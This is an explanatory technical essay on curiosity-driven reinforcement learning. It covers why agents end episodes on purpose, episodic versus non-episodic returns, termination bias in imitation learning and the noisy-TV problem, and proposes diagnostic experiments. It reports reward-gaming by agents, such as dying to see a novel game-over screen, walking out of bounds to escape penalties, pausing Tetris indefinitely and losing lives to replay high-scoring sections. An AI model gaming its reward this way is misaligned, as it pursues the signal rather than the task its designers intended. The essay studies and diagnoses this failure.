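A per-episode bonus worked much better on unlimited maps, with an average reward of 0.87. Each death renewed that bonus, but the agents still usually reached the goal. They also earned a reward for reaching it, which gave them a reason to stay alive. Henaff and colleagues did not test for deliberate deaths, so it is unknown how many of the failures were deliberate.

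When novelty was also measured by the text messages that appear during play, the lifetime bonus scored 0.99 on unlimited maps. The messages are much the same on every map, so again a fresh level offers little novelty. The risk should be greatest for bonuses that respond to the whole picture or to exact details of a level, because these can differ from one level to the next.

*NetHack*, a dungeon game that generates new levels for every game, may be such a case. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) predicts that rewards for novelty or surprise will probably not be enough there, since the agent constantly reaches new states. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) cites earlier work in which RND, NovelD and E3B did no better than the game reward alone on several *NetHack* tasks. That would make sense if almost every state gives about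 the same novelty reward, in which case $s$ in the inequality would be close to $p$ and the agent would lose little by restarting. But an agent that gets no useful guidance from its bonus won't necessarily end its own episodes.

Standard training methods can train an agent to decide when to restart. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) gave simulated robots an extra control for resetting themselves and penalized them for using it. Many earned reward about as fast as robots with predefined resets, and a few did better. However, these robots were trained on a task reward rather than a reward for novelty.

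The obvious test is to train the same curious agent twice, restarting it on the old level in one run and on a new level in the other, and compare how often it dies. No such experiment seems to have been published.

### Settling on quitting too early

In the worked example, the agent knows exactly what lies beyond the pit. A real agent has to estimate $p$ from experience, and at first it has seen only the left edge. If it assumes that the whole game gives a reward of 0.02 per step, it will estimate that restarting loses 0.02 of reward, at any pit and any discount factor. A bonus of $10/\sqrt{n}$ stays above that for 249,999 deaths. At the pit ten steps from the start, an agent that knew about the far side would have stopped ending its episodes there after 776 deaths.

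Early deaths can prevent the agent from correcting this mistake. Many training methods make an action more likely when it leads to more reward than expected. The first few falls into the pit earn more than expected because the game-over screen is new, so the agent starts to fall in more often and sees less of the far side. By the time the screen is familiar, the agent may hardly ever jump, and it has no evidence that jumping would be better.

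The agent may still cross the pit by accident now and then, and it will earn a large novelty reward when it does. But that reward is temporary too. Burda and colleagues stress that novelty rewards disappear with time, so a policy has to learn to use them to reach new states nearby while they last. A few lucky jumps could use up some of the reward for the far side before training has made the jump reliable.

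The closest experimental parallel is *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), although its agents don't die. Metoyer trained agents in a small grid world to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned a reward for reaching the goal. They also had three "needs" that grew over time, and they earned intrinsic reward for relieving them by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Some agents also had a button that reset all three needs at once and gave them the reward for relieving those needs.

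Pressing the button could earn an agent at most 0.75 in intrinsic reward per episode, however often it pressed. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the grid and found that in every one an agent could earn more than that in total by reaching the goal. The best plan was to press the button once or twice and then solve the task. Yet agents with the button learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second environment, they learned it in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

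These agents kept choosing actions almost at random rather than fixating on the button. The follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), used a different intrinsic reward and recorded how often agents pressed such a button. Early in training they pressed it more often than chance, but near the end they pressed it on 7.9% of steps, below the 14.3% expected from choosing among seven actions at random. They collected 0.637 of a possible 0.640 in intrinsic reward per episode, but solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs. The easy reward seems to have left them with too little incentive to learn anything harder.

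A curious agent at the pit could fail in the same way by settling for the easy reward of the game-over screen. The parallel is loose, because the button reset the agent's needs and not the game, and its reward did not fade with use as novelty does. But Metoyer shows that a common training algorithm can miss the better policy even when that policy clearly earns more reward.

More random exploration is the natural remedy, since the agent only has to cross the pit often enough to learn what is there, but it may be hard to get right. Metoyer cites experiments by Çağatan and Zhao in which language-model agents, trained in text versions of small grid worlds, got stuck in locally rewarding strategies before discovering safer ones. Adding a little randomness to their actions had no effect, and adding a lot made training unstable.

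## How does the treatment of an episode's end change what the agent learns?

The worked example calculates the reward an agent loses by restarting with a non-episodic return, which continues through the reset. Most training code uses an episodic return, which counts everything after death as zero. An agent that dies therefore misses any positive rewards it would have received by living and avoids any negative ones. As a result, positive rewards can teach it to survive and negative rewards can teach it to end the episode, even if the rewards carry no information about the task.

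### Why zero is not neutral

Suppose the figure in the platform game receives the same reward $c$ at every step, whatever it does. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the episodic return is

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 0.1$, falling into the pit on the first step gives 0.1 and staying alive forever gives 10, so the agent learns to avoid the pit. With $c = -0.1$, the same two choices give −0.1 and −10, so the agent learns to fall in as soon as it can, and neither agent learns anything about the door.

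With a non-episodic return, rewards continue after each death, so a constant reward of $c$ per step gives a return of $c/(1-\gamma)$ whether or not the agent dies. Adding a constant to every reward therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not affect their ranking. With an episodic return, the added constant favours long episodes if it is positive and short ones if it is negative.

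*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. The agent avoids actions that lead to certain death if no reward can be negative, and takes such an action whenever one is available if no reward can be positive. The proof treats death as having the same value as a state that gives a reward of zero forever.

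Real agents also learn to end their own episodes. Irpan (2018) passes on a story from a coworker who was training an agent to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Because positive reward was hard to reach and negative reward was plentiful, the agent learned to walk out. Irpan had not seen a video of this behavior.

*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) reports a controlled test. In one task, a simulated controller balances a double pendulum and normally receives positive rewards. Kobayashi subtracted 10, the largest reward available in a step, from every reward. With the value after the episode's end set to the usual zero, the average score fell from 8,662 to 35.5 for one training algorithm and from 5,501 to 35.6 for another. The pendulum and the goal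 had not changed, but failing quickly now gave the highest return.

The same thing happened on a physical robot, a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar. The robot had to swing as widely as possible with its joints moving together. Its reward was always negative, and an episode ended in failure if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. When future reward after the end counted as zero, the robot learned to reach that failure as fast as possible.

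### What imitation learning found first

Researchers have studied this bias most closely in imitation learning, where the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In one common method, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that the agent's action in a given state came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with $D$. Designers can turn $D$ into a reward in several ways, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice matters a great deal when the return stops at the end of the episode.

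The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate its effect with an expert that walks from a first state to a second and then to the goal, which ends the episode. An imitator could instead go back from the second state to the first and then repeat the route. They calculate that the first step gives a reward of about 0.3, the step to the goal gives 0.477, and the step back gives almost nothing. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the direct route returns about 0.77 and the route with one loop returns about 1.06. The direct route would return more only if the reward for the first step were less than about 0.01.

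They also trained an agent without demonstrations, using a discriminator that had learned nothing and gave 0.5 for every action, so the agent got the same positive reward at every step. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose, this agent reached about a third of the expert's score. It did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly, so a designer who saw only the score might have credited the discriminator.

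The reward $\log D$ is never positive, so it can encourage the agent to end the episode early. A third option, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues write that agents trained this way commonly end the episode early instead of trying to imitate the expert.

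Their remedy is to stop assuming that the end is worth zero. The discriminator also learns a reward $r_{\text{end}}$ for the state after the end, and the agent counts that reward as continuing forever:

$$\text{value after the end} = \frac{r_{\text{end}}}{1-\gamma}$$

On two tasks with a simulated robot arm, an agent with the reward $-\log(1-D)$ and no such correction failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected agent learned quickly.

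In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned the three-state example into a pair of tests for training code. The agent starts in the first state and can only move to the second. From there it can go back or move to the third, which ends the episode. If it never enters the third state, the episode ends after ten steps. In EarlyTerm+, every state gives a reward of +1, so the agent should keep moving between the first two states. In EarlyTerm−, every state gives −1, so the agent should enter the third state as soon as it can.

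Three implementations of the same imitation method each ran 15 times with demonstrations from an expert that always did the right thing. Two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random in EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded in EarlyTerm− and failed in EarlyTerm+. Each implementation had a built-in bias for or against ending the episode that was strong enough to override the demonstrations.

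Another method in the test learned its reward from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. The clips were all equally long and every state gave the same reward, so the comparisons contained no information. The reward function therefore stayed at its random initial values, and some runs matched the expert by luck while others did no better than random play.

An environment with three states is too small to show what happens when an episode can end in several ways. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) used five small grid worlds. In two of them, only success ended the episode. In the other three, a wrong door or a pool of lava could also end it.

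With the always-positive reward, episodes ran to the time limit in every grid world. The agents solved 3% of the episodes in the easiest one and none in the rest. With the always-negative reward, they solved both of the grid worlds where success was the only way to end an episode early. One of these, an empty room, needed no trained discriminator, because the incentive to stop losing reward was enough to lead the agent to the goal.

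Results were worse in tasks where the agent could also end the episode without succeeding. In one task, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. With a constant negative reward and no trained discriminator, the agent tended to open the nearest door and chose correctly in 38% of recorded episodes. Training the discriminator raised this to 93%. The two-signed reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$ reached 97%, with slightly longer episodes. Jena and colleagues take the shorter episodes and lower success rate under the negative reward as a sign that it made agents quit. The 4-point gap in this task is small for three training runs, but the gaps were 8 and 12 percentage points in the other two tasks with wrong endings.

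Jena and colleagues conclude that using both positive and negative rewards overcomes the incentive to quit, whereas Kostrikov and colleagues saw agents with the same formula quit early. Both can be right. Jena's proof compares complete routes and assumes a positive reward for every expert action and an equal penalty for every other action. An agent early in training rarely takes the expert action, so until it improves, most of its steps bring a penalty.

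Learning a value for the end of an episode is also an imperfect remedy, because it gives every ending the same value. If the expert's episodes end in success, the agent learns to value failure as well. The corrected agent chose the red door out of the four only 26% of the time.

### Why curious agents played without a "done" flag

Novelty rewards based on counts, forward-model errors or RND errors are never negative, so a curious agent with an episodic return has a reason to stay alive that has little to do with what it is curious about. In the worked example, an agent on new ground expects a return of $p/(1-\gamma) = 10$ from playing on. If it dies, it loses 5.12 of this under a non-episodic return, because it can walk back and continue, and all 10 under an episodic return. The first game-over screen gives a reward of exactly 10, so the agent gains nothing by dying under an episodic return,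 whereas it gains from three deaths under a non-episodic one.

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the difference is smaller, and the number of worthwhile deaths drops from 148 to 99. At $\gamma = 0$ there is no difference, since the agent ignores the future in either case.

An episodic return makes a curious agent less likely to die just to see the game-over screen, but it can also keep the agent alive when staying alive achieves nothing. If the figure is stuck at the locked door and the agent receives 0.01 per step, a non-episodic agent gains 0.62 by restarting. An episodic agent would lose $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ and gain nothing, so it stays at the door.

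Burda and colleagues removed the "done" flag, which marks the end of an episode, from their study of 54 environments because it gives away information about the task, and they wanted to know what curiosity alone could achieve. An agent in *Breakout* that earns +1 for every step it survives will keep the ball in play and score well without any curiosity. If the rewards were negative, the agent would try to end the game as fast as possible. With the flag left in, good scores could have come from avoiding death, much as the Hopper agent got a third of the expert's score from a constant reward. Burda and colleagues say that earlier experiments without a task reward had neglected this problem.

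In their later work on RND, Burda and colleagues argue that if the return of their imaginary player, Alice, stopped at the game over, she might be too cautious to try the tricky manoeuvre. Failure would count as losing all her future reward, not just the time it takes to replay the beginning.

Using the numbers from the worked example, suppose playing safe returns 10 and the manoeuvre succeeds one time in five. With an episodic return, failure is worth 0, so success would have to return more than 50 to justify an attempt. With a non-episodic return, failure still leaves $10 - 5.12 = 4.88$, so success would have to return only more than about 30.5. These calculations ignore the bonus for the game-over screen, which would lower both thresholds.

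Burda and colleagues tested episodic and non-episodic returns in *Montezuma's Revenge* with agents that received only the RND bonus. The agents with the non-episodic return explored more, with one reaching 21 rooms, and also collected more points. Four of the five runs with the longer horizon ($\gamma = 0.999$) had a best score of 6,700.

The experiment supports the argument about Alice, since an overly cautious agent should do worse in a game with many deadly obstacles. It doesn't show that caution caused the result, because Burda and colleagues did not report how often each kind of agent took risks or died.

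When the agents also trained on the game score, those with a non-episodic novelty return again found more rooms than those with an episodic one, but by a smaller margin. The two groups had similar scores. Burda and colleagues think the game score helped both kinds of agent keep useful behaviour.

### Two returns for one agent

A non-episodic return is risky for the game score. Suppose picking up the key also earns a point, the key is 20 steps from the left edge with a pit beside it, and the door is 200 steps further on. Every reset puts the key back. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that takes the key, falls into the pit and repeats this forever has a return of

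$$\frac{0.99^{20}}{1-0.99^{21}} \approx 4.30$$

An agent that goes on to the door each time scores two points every 221 steps instead of one every 21, so its return is only about 1.04. If the return stops at the end of the episode, going on to the door becomes the better choice, because taking the key and then opening the door is worth about 0.93, while taking the key and dying is worth about 0.82.

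Burda and colleagues therefore wanted the return for novelty to continue through the reset and the return for score to stop there. A single value estimate can't do both. But the total return is a sum, so they could split it into a part for score and a part for novelty and give the network two outputs, called *value heads*, one for each:

$$V = V_{\text{ext}} + V_{\text{int}}$$

The two heads have separate training targets:

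$$\text{target}_{\text{ext}} = r_{\text{ext}} + (1-\text{done})\,\gamma_{\text{ext}} V_{\text{ext}}(s')$$

$$\text{target}_{\text{int}} = r_{\text{int}} + \gamma_{\text{int}} V_{\text{int}}(s')$$

When the agent dies, only the target for the novelty head still includes what the agent can find after the reset. The two heads can also have different discount factors. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, scores improved greatly when Burda and colleagues raised the discount factor for the game score from 0.99 to 0.999.

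A second head was expected to help even when both returns were episodic, since it gives the network more to learn from, but a single head did slightly better. The benefit of two heads seems to come from letting the two returns differ.

Burda and colleagues do not report seeing an agent die for points, but a bug in their code once created the conditions for it. According to an OpenAI blog post, the bug set an array to zero, which made the score return non-episodic. The researchers noticed only because the value estimate for the score looked "suspiciously periodic". OpenAI reports that performance improved whenever the researchers fixed a bug, but does not say whether this one had made agents die more often.

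Bootstrapping past the end of an episode can also go wrong if the agent uses the value of the wrong state. Kobayashi tried bootstrapping on the double pendulum from the agent's value estimate for the final, fallen state. One algorithm then balanced the pendulum well with positive rewards and fairly well with negative ones, but the other failed with both. No training step begins in the fallen state, so the agent's estimate for it is largely a guess. In a non-episodic return like the one Burda and colleagues describe, the value should come from the start of the next episode, which the agent visits often.

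### Could a novelty bonus become negative?

Some newer bonuses subtract an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, so that an agent earns roughly nothing for watching television static. If the estimate is too high, the bonus is negative. With an episodic return, this could teach a curious agent to end the episode to avoid further negative bonuses, rather than to see the game-over screen. This is an inference from results in imitation learning and robot control, and nobody seems to have tested it on curious agents.

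A small error in the noise estimate would be enough to make falling into the pit better than staying put. Suppose the prediction error at the familiar left edge is 0.02 and the noise estimate is 0.03. The agent then receives −0.01 per step, for a discounted total of −1 if it stays there forever at $\gamma = 0.99$. Falling into the pit stops the loss even if the game-over screen gives no reward. New ground beyond the pit might still give a positive bonus, but an agent early in training has no experience of it. The imitation agents whose reward could be positive or negative were in a similar position, because their reward was mostly negative at first.

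A non-episodic return would remove this motive to end the episode if the estimate was too high by the same amount everywhere. If the excess varied from place to place, the agent would still have a reason to avoid the places where it was largest, and restarting might be the quickest way to leave them. The designer could also replace negative bonuses with zero. But then random errors above the estimate would earn a reward and those below it would bring no penalty, so the agent would again get a small reward for watching static.

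Rescaling the bonus could have the same effect if the designer also subtracted its running average, as is common for other inputs to a network. Every below-average bonus would then become negative, and the agent would be penalized for each step it spent somewhere familiar. RND only divides the bonus by a positive number, which can't change its sign.

### Agents that quit or stall without curiosity

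Agents without a novelty reward also end episodes or refuse to continue them. One common reason is a penalty at every step. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) simulated a pendulum whose controller had one adjustable number, so they could plot the result for every setting. At each step, the controller received a penalty for the pendulum's lean away from upright and for the force it used. The best setting gently pushed the pendulum back up.

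When Hämäläinen and colleagues also ended the episode if the pendulum leaned too far, the plot showed a second attractive setting, in which the agent pushed the pendulum over to stop the negative rewards. Adding a bonus for staying alive, or replacing the negative rewards with positive ones, removed this second setting. They also suggest a penalty for ending the episode.

An agent may also die to avoid a part of the game where it scores less. *Trial without Error* (2017) reports that agents playing the Atari game *Road Runner* learn to lose a life at a precise moment on level 1 so that they repeat part of it. They do this because they earn more points there than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. Losing one life doesn't end the game, so a return summed until the final game over would still include the repeated points.

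Other programs stall. Tom Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, recorded a person playing Nintendo games and looked for numbers in the console's memory that went up as the person made progress. A program then searched for button presses that raised those numbers. In *Tetris*, it paused the game just before it was about to lose and left it paused, since any other move made its numbers worse. It also paused *Bubble Bobble*, but there pausing gave it more chances to search, and it eventually found a good move and played on.

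Murphy's program planned ahead by search and did not learn a policy from rewards. But a learning agent could stall for a similar reason if it had a pause button and faced a large penalty for losing.

### How to find out why an agent keeps dying

If a curious agent dies more often than one that presses buttons at random, a researcher can first check the training code by running it on the two EarlyTerm tasks. With an episodic return, the agent should stay in EarlyTerm+ and leave in EarlyTerm−. If the return continues through the reset, staying and leaving are worth the same, so the agent should have no strong preference. A check like this might have helped OpenAI find its bug sooner.

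The next step is to log the bonus on the last transition of every episode and on the first one after the reset, and to see how both change with the number of deaths. If these bonuses are no larger than the bonus on an ordinary step, the novelty of dying can't explain the deaths. Larger bonuses could explain the deaths, but only if the agent gains more from them than it loses by restarting.

Three changes to the training can separate the causes. Each has to be tested by training a new agent from scratch, because an agent that has already learned to die may keep doing so even after the cause is removed.

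The first option is to show the bonus model a copy of the previous frame in place of the game-over screen, while leaving the game itself unchanged. A black frame would be a poor substitute because it would be new to the agent for the first few deaths. The researcher should also set the bonus to zero for the jump back to the start, which can be surprising too.

The second option is to switch the terminal value, which makes an episodic return non-episodic or vice versa. Two value heads make it possible to do this separately for novelty and score.

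The third check is to add a small positive constant to every reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant of 0.02 adds 2 to the discounted return of an agent that never dies. With an episodic return, this discourages the agent from ending the episode for any reason, so a change in behavior is evidence of negative rewards only if blanking the frame made no difference. With a non-episodic return, the constant should not change the agent's behavior. If it does, the code may be cutting the return off somewhere.

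| Why the agent dies | Blank the final frame | Switch the terminal value | Add a positive constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen is novel | Fewer deaths | Fewer deaths if the novelty return now stops at death | Fewer deaths only if the return already stops at death |
| Rewards are mostly negative and the return stops at death | No change | Fewer deaths if the return now continues | Fewer deaths once the average reward is positive |
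| It can score the same points again after a reset | No change | Fewer deaths if the score return now stops at death | No change |
| The start offers more novelty than the place where it dies | No change | Fewer deaths if the novelty return now stops at death | No change |

An agent that dies because it jumps badly should die about as often with the blank frame as without it. The agent may still improve when the researcher adds a constant to an episodic return, because the constant rewards it for surviving.

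These predictions assume that training finds the policy with the highest return, but it often doesn't. Irpan cites Henderson and colleagues, who found that just multiplying the reward by a constant can change performance significantly. They also found that five training runs, a common number in published experiments, may be too few to tell a real difference from luck. Death rates are likely to vary at least as much as performance, so a researcher would need to repeat each comparison many times.

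## How does the noisy-TV problem differ from a game-over screen?

A curious agent can earn reward for prediction error by dying to see a game-over screen or by watching a television that shows static. The agent's error on the game-over screen falls as it sees the screen more often, but its error on the static doesn't, because static contains nothing to learn. The two problems therefore need different fixes, although some games mix them.

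### Why static keeps its reward

Suppose the platform game has a television that shows either 0 or 1 at each step, at random. A forward model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average, 0.5. It is then wrong by 0.5 every time, so the reward, which is the squared error, is still 0.25 after a million steps. If the television always showed 1, the model would learn to predict 1 and the reward would fall to zero.

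A bigger random picture gives a bigger lasting reward. Some cells in the *Curiosity-Critic* grid world show 200 random black-or-white pixels. Even the best possible model has a squared error of $200 \times 0.25 = 50$ there, so its prediction is $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$ away from the true picture.

In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues put the point more generally. They define the reward as the *surprisal* of what happens next, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the outcome. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, the expected reward is

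$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

This is the *entropy* of the transition, a measure of its randomness. It is 0 for a certain outcome, 0.69 for a coin toss and 2.30 for a television that jumps to one of ten equally likely channels. An agent with a perfect model would therefore seek the most random transitions it could find. In practice, the researchers used squared error, so the reward that remains with a perfect model is the variance of the outcome.

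Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write each observation as the sum of two parts:

$$o' = g(s', a) + \epsilon$$

The first part depends on the new state $s'$ and the action $a$, so a model can learn it. The second, $\epsilon$, is noise unrelated to how the game works. A game-over screen that always looks the same has no $\epsilon$, while static on a television is almost entirely $\epsilon$.

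Watching the television also leaves the figure where it is, whereas the game-over screen forces a walk back. In the worked example, new ground gives 0.1 per step, so a television next to the figure only has to give more than that per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the game-over screen has to give more than 5.12 to make up for the walk. An episodic return can stop an agent from dying for novelty, but not from watching the television, since the agent stays alive while it watches.

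### The test in a maze

Burda and colleagues saw no sign of this problem in their ordinary games, so they built a 3D maze with nine rooms in the Unity game engine to produce it. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal. It can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it gets one point for reaching the goal. Agents trained on that point alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time.

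The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This remote control makes the test harder for inverse-dynamics features, which should leave out a television that flickers by itself. When the agent can change the channel, a new picture is evidence that it did so, and including the picture in the features helps identify the agent's action.

Burda and colleagues found that agents learned much more slowly with the television in the maze, whether they used inverse-dynamics or random features. Given enough time, though, in some runs the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently. The point for reaching the goal may have helped because, like the reward from the TV, it doesn't fade with repetition. The experiment shows that a noisy TV can badly delay a curious agent that also has a task, but it doesn't show that the agent stays stuck there forever.

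The researchers' remark that their games showed no such effect needs a qualification. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) report a natural noisy TV in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, which they noticed in gameplay videos of a curious agent. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Whenever the car enters or leaves a maze, the game moves the banks to new random places. An agent with inverse-dynamics features and no reward besides curiosity drove in and out repeatedly. It also kept dropping dynamite, because it could not predict when the dynamite would explode.

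This agent's score went up because banks sometimes reappeared right on top of the car. Burda and colleagues judged their agents by score, and by that measure this one would have been a success. Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead measured how much of the maze the car crossed, which fell sharply as the score rose. Leaving the maze resets part of the game, much as dying does, but its appeal doesn't wear off because it comes from the banks' random positions.

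Burda and colleagues also found a source of noise that an agent could reach only by staying alive. When curious agents played both sides of *Pong*, the rallies eventually became so long that the game software broke. It began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the players. A curious agent that kept the ball in play long enough could earn a lasting reward from those colours.

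### Stuck between two rooms

The best-documented accidental case comes from the RND experiments in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Burda and colleagues used *sticky actions* to keep agents from memorising a fixed sequence of button presses. With sticky actions, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. OpenAI says in its post about the work that the researchers knew about the noisy-TV problem but still expected curiosity to work in a game with so little randomness.

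"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" compared RND with a forward-model bonus and kept the rest of the agent the same. The forward model had to predict random features of the next screen from the current screen and the action. By the end of training, the agent with this bonus was moving back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary, the model cannot predict whether one more step will take the agent into the next room, because that depends on whether the game repeats an earlier action.

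Suppose the figure crosses into the second room three times out of four, and a single feature is 0 in the first room and 4 in the second. The best prediction is 3. The squared error is 1 when the figure crosses and 9 when it doesn't, so the average is 3, and training can't lower it. Sticky actions make all the other steps random too, but in the middle of a room a repeated action shifts the figure by only a few pixels, so the error is tiny. Randomness gives a large reward only where the possible outcomes look very different.

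The agent with the forward-model bonus scored 400 on average, against 8,152 for RND. An agent with no curiosity reward scored 2,497, so the bonus lowered the score in this game. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Private Eye*, where the forward-model agent scored 33 and RND 8,666, and in *Pitfall!*, where no method scored any points. But sticky actions don't always cause this behaviour. In *Venture*, the forward-model agent scored 1,712, not far below RND's 1,859.

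### Four sources of prediction error

In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a model's prediction can be wrong:

1. **Too little data.** The model has trained on few similar examples.
2. **Randomness.** The thing it has to predict is partly a matter of chance.
3. **A misspecified model.** The model lacks information it would need, or is too simple to represent the answer.
4. **Learning dynamics.** A good enough model exists, but training fails to find it.

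Prediction error is a sign of novelty only when it comes from a lack of data. The error on a static game-over screen is of this kind, and it goes away after the agent dies a few more times. The error at the noisy TV and the room boundary comes from randomness, so it stays however much data the agent collects.

A fixed game-over screen can keep attracting some agents, for example because the predictor forgets the screen between deaths. Forgetting seems to fit best under learning dynamics, since the predictor could represent the screen but training doesn't preserve what it learned. In that case, the remedy is to change how the predictor trains, and estimating the game's noise wouldn't help.

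Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain why the sources are hard to separate. They split a model's expected squared error into three terms:

$$\text{total error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias} + \text{variance}$$

Noise is the randomness of the outcome. Bias is the error the model would make on average if it were trained on many different samples of experience, and variance is how much its predictions would differ between those samples. A curious agent should look for high variance, because more experience would reduce it. But the agent observes only its total prediction error, which can be just as large when the noise is high and the variance is zero.

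### Cases that mix the two

A game-over screen can be completely familiar even when the moment of death is random. Suppose the agent's character can step on a trapdoor that opens with probability $q$ and otherwise does nothing. A fully trained forward model can represent both outcomes but can't predict which one will come next. If the squared distance between the game-over screen and the ordinary screen is 10, the model's average squared error is $10\,q(1-q)$. The error is 0 if the trapdoor always opens and 1.6 if it opens a fifth of the time.

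An agent that steps on the trapdoor gives up the 0.1 it would have earned on new ground and has a chance $q$ of dying and having to walk back. In the worked example, the walk back loses it about 5.02 in reward, so the expected loss at $q = 0.2$ is about 1.10. The agent gains more than that from the uncertainty, and since the error never falls, it would keep stepping on the trapdoor and die one time in five. With these numbers, the gain exceeds the expected loss for any $q$ between about 2% and 48%.

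Such an agent would die repeatedly without getting any reward for the game-over screen itself, and once its model had learned the screen, a death that was certain to happen would give it no reward. Nobody seems to have looked for this pattern in a real game. The pattern can't explain why RND agents kept jumping over skulls in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because RND's bonus doesn't depend on whether a transition was predictable.

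If a game-over screen shows one of 100 fixed tips at random, RND's bonus eventually disappears as it learns the tips. A forward model can learn them too, but it can't learn which one will come next, so some prediction error remains. If the screen instead shows the final score, and the score was visible during play, a forward model can learn to predict it even though the screen varies from game to game.

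A game can also look random when it isn't. Suppose the trapdoor opens every seventh second, but the timer isn't on the screen. A model that sees only the current screen can only guess when it will open, so the error stays high. A model that remembers earlier screens could learn the timing. Burda and colleagues say that partial observability, a poor learning algorithm or too limited a model can lead to "exactly the same problem" as true randomness. *Montezuma's Revenge* also hides information, since its screen shows how many keys the player is carrying but not how many it has used.

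### Is RND immune to noise?

OpenAI says RND's design makes it "immune to the noisy-TV problem" because it removes two of the four sources of error. The target network never changes, so the right answer for a given screen is not random. The predictor has the same architecture as the target, so it can represent that answer, and the screen contains all the information the predictor needs.

The argument holds at the boundary between two rooms. RND only has to match the target's output for the room that appears, not predict which room comes next, and both rooms soon become familiar.

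But the argument covers randomness in what happens next, not randomness in the picture. Static almost never shows the same frame twice. With 200 black-or-white pixels there are $2^{200}$ possible frames, a number with 61 digits, and the predictor has trained on hardly any of them. The error then comes from too little data, but no amount of play can remove it.

RND can detect new rooms only because its predictor copies the target badly on unfamiliar pictures, as in the test with handwritten digits. This also makes RND respond to static.

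Whether RND gets trapped can therefore depend on the input to the bonus. In *Curiosity-Critic*, RND was trapped by the random half of the grid when it received the pixels, but spent 52.8% of its last 5,000 steps in the predictable half when it received only the agent's position. Position is a safe input in a grid world, but in most video games the agent has only the picture.

Noise distracted RND in several experiments. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* an extra action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. They found that both RND and curiosity with inverse-dynamics features did worse with this action available, and they suggest that RND remains vulnerable if the trap contains many new states. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried a television around a maze and could watch white noise at any time. RND did no better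 than an agent without a curiosity reward. Adding a memory for past surprises made the agent watch less, and it then did slightly better than the agent without curiosity.

Hou and colleagues added a noise control to MountainCar, a task where a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. Setting the control above zero froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. Coverage, the share of 100 position-and-speed bins that an agent visited, fell from 45.5% to 28.0% for RND and from 90.9% to 12.8% for curiosity with inverse-dynamics features. RND was far less affected, although it had explored less to begin with. Part of the drop may have a cause other than attraction to noise, because an agent that set the control at random would waste about half of its steps with the car frozen.

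The damage can also be small. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares RND with SGCRL, a method that trains an agent to reach a given goal, in a maze with a noisy room. RND agents spent roughly two to four times as long in that room, but the noise lowered their success rate by about 11%, against 8% for SGCRL. The agents couldn't control the noise, so we can't tell from this result how they would have behaved if they could.

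### Televisions that the agent controls

Recent benchmarks often let the agent trigger the noise itself. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) built five such tasks, in which the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears.

Three are grid worlds in which the agent must cross a series of rooms or fetch an object from behind a locked door. The "drop" action, which has no other use in these tasks, randomly recolours the floor or a coloured orb. In the fourth, a simulated four-legged robot explores a maze, and the walls change colour whenever one of its controls passes a threshold. In the last, a robot arm presses buttons in a three-by-three puzzle, and pressing the centre button changes the arm's appearance.

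Joseph and colleagues trained seven kinds of agent on these tasks and on seven others without added noise, with five runs each. The agents all used the same world model and differed only in their intrinsic reward. They received no task reward, so the researchers measured how often the agents happened to succeed or how much of the environment they covered.

Two of the rewards come from disagreement between models. Plan2Explore, an earlier method, trains five networks to predict the next state and uses the variance of their predictions as the reward. On static, all five learn to predict the average, so their predictions converge and the reward disappears. Their predictions still differ for things the agent has seen only once or twice, so disagreement measures the error that more data would remove.

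CIG, short for Conditional Information Gain, adds a correction for repetition. The agent plans by imagining 15 steps ahead, and the reward for step $t$ of the plan is

$$r_t = \log(\text{disagreement}_t + \text{noise level} - \text{overlap}_t)$$

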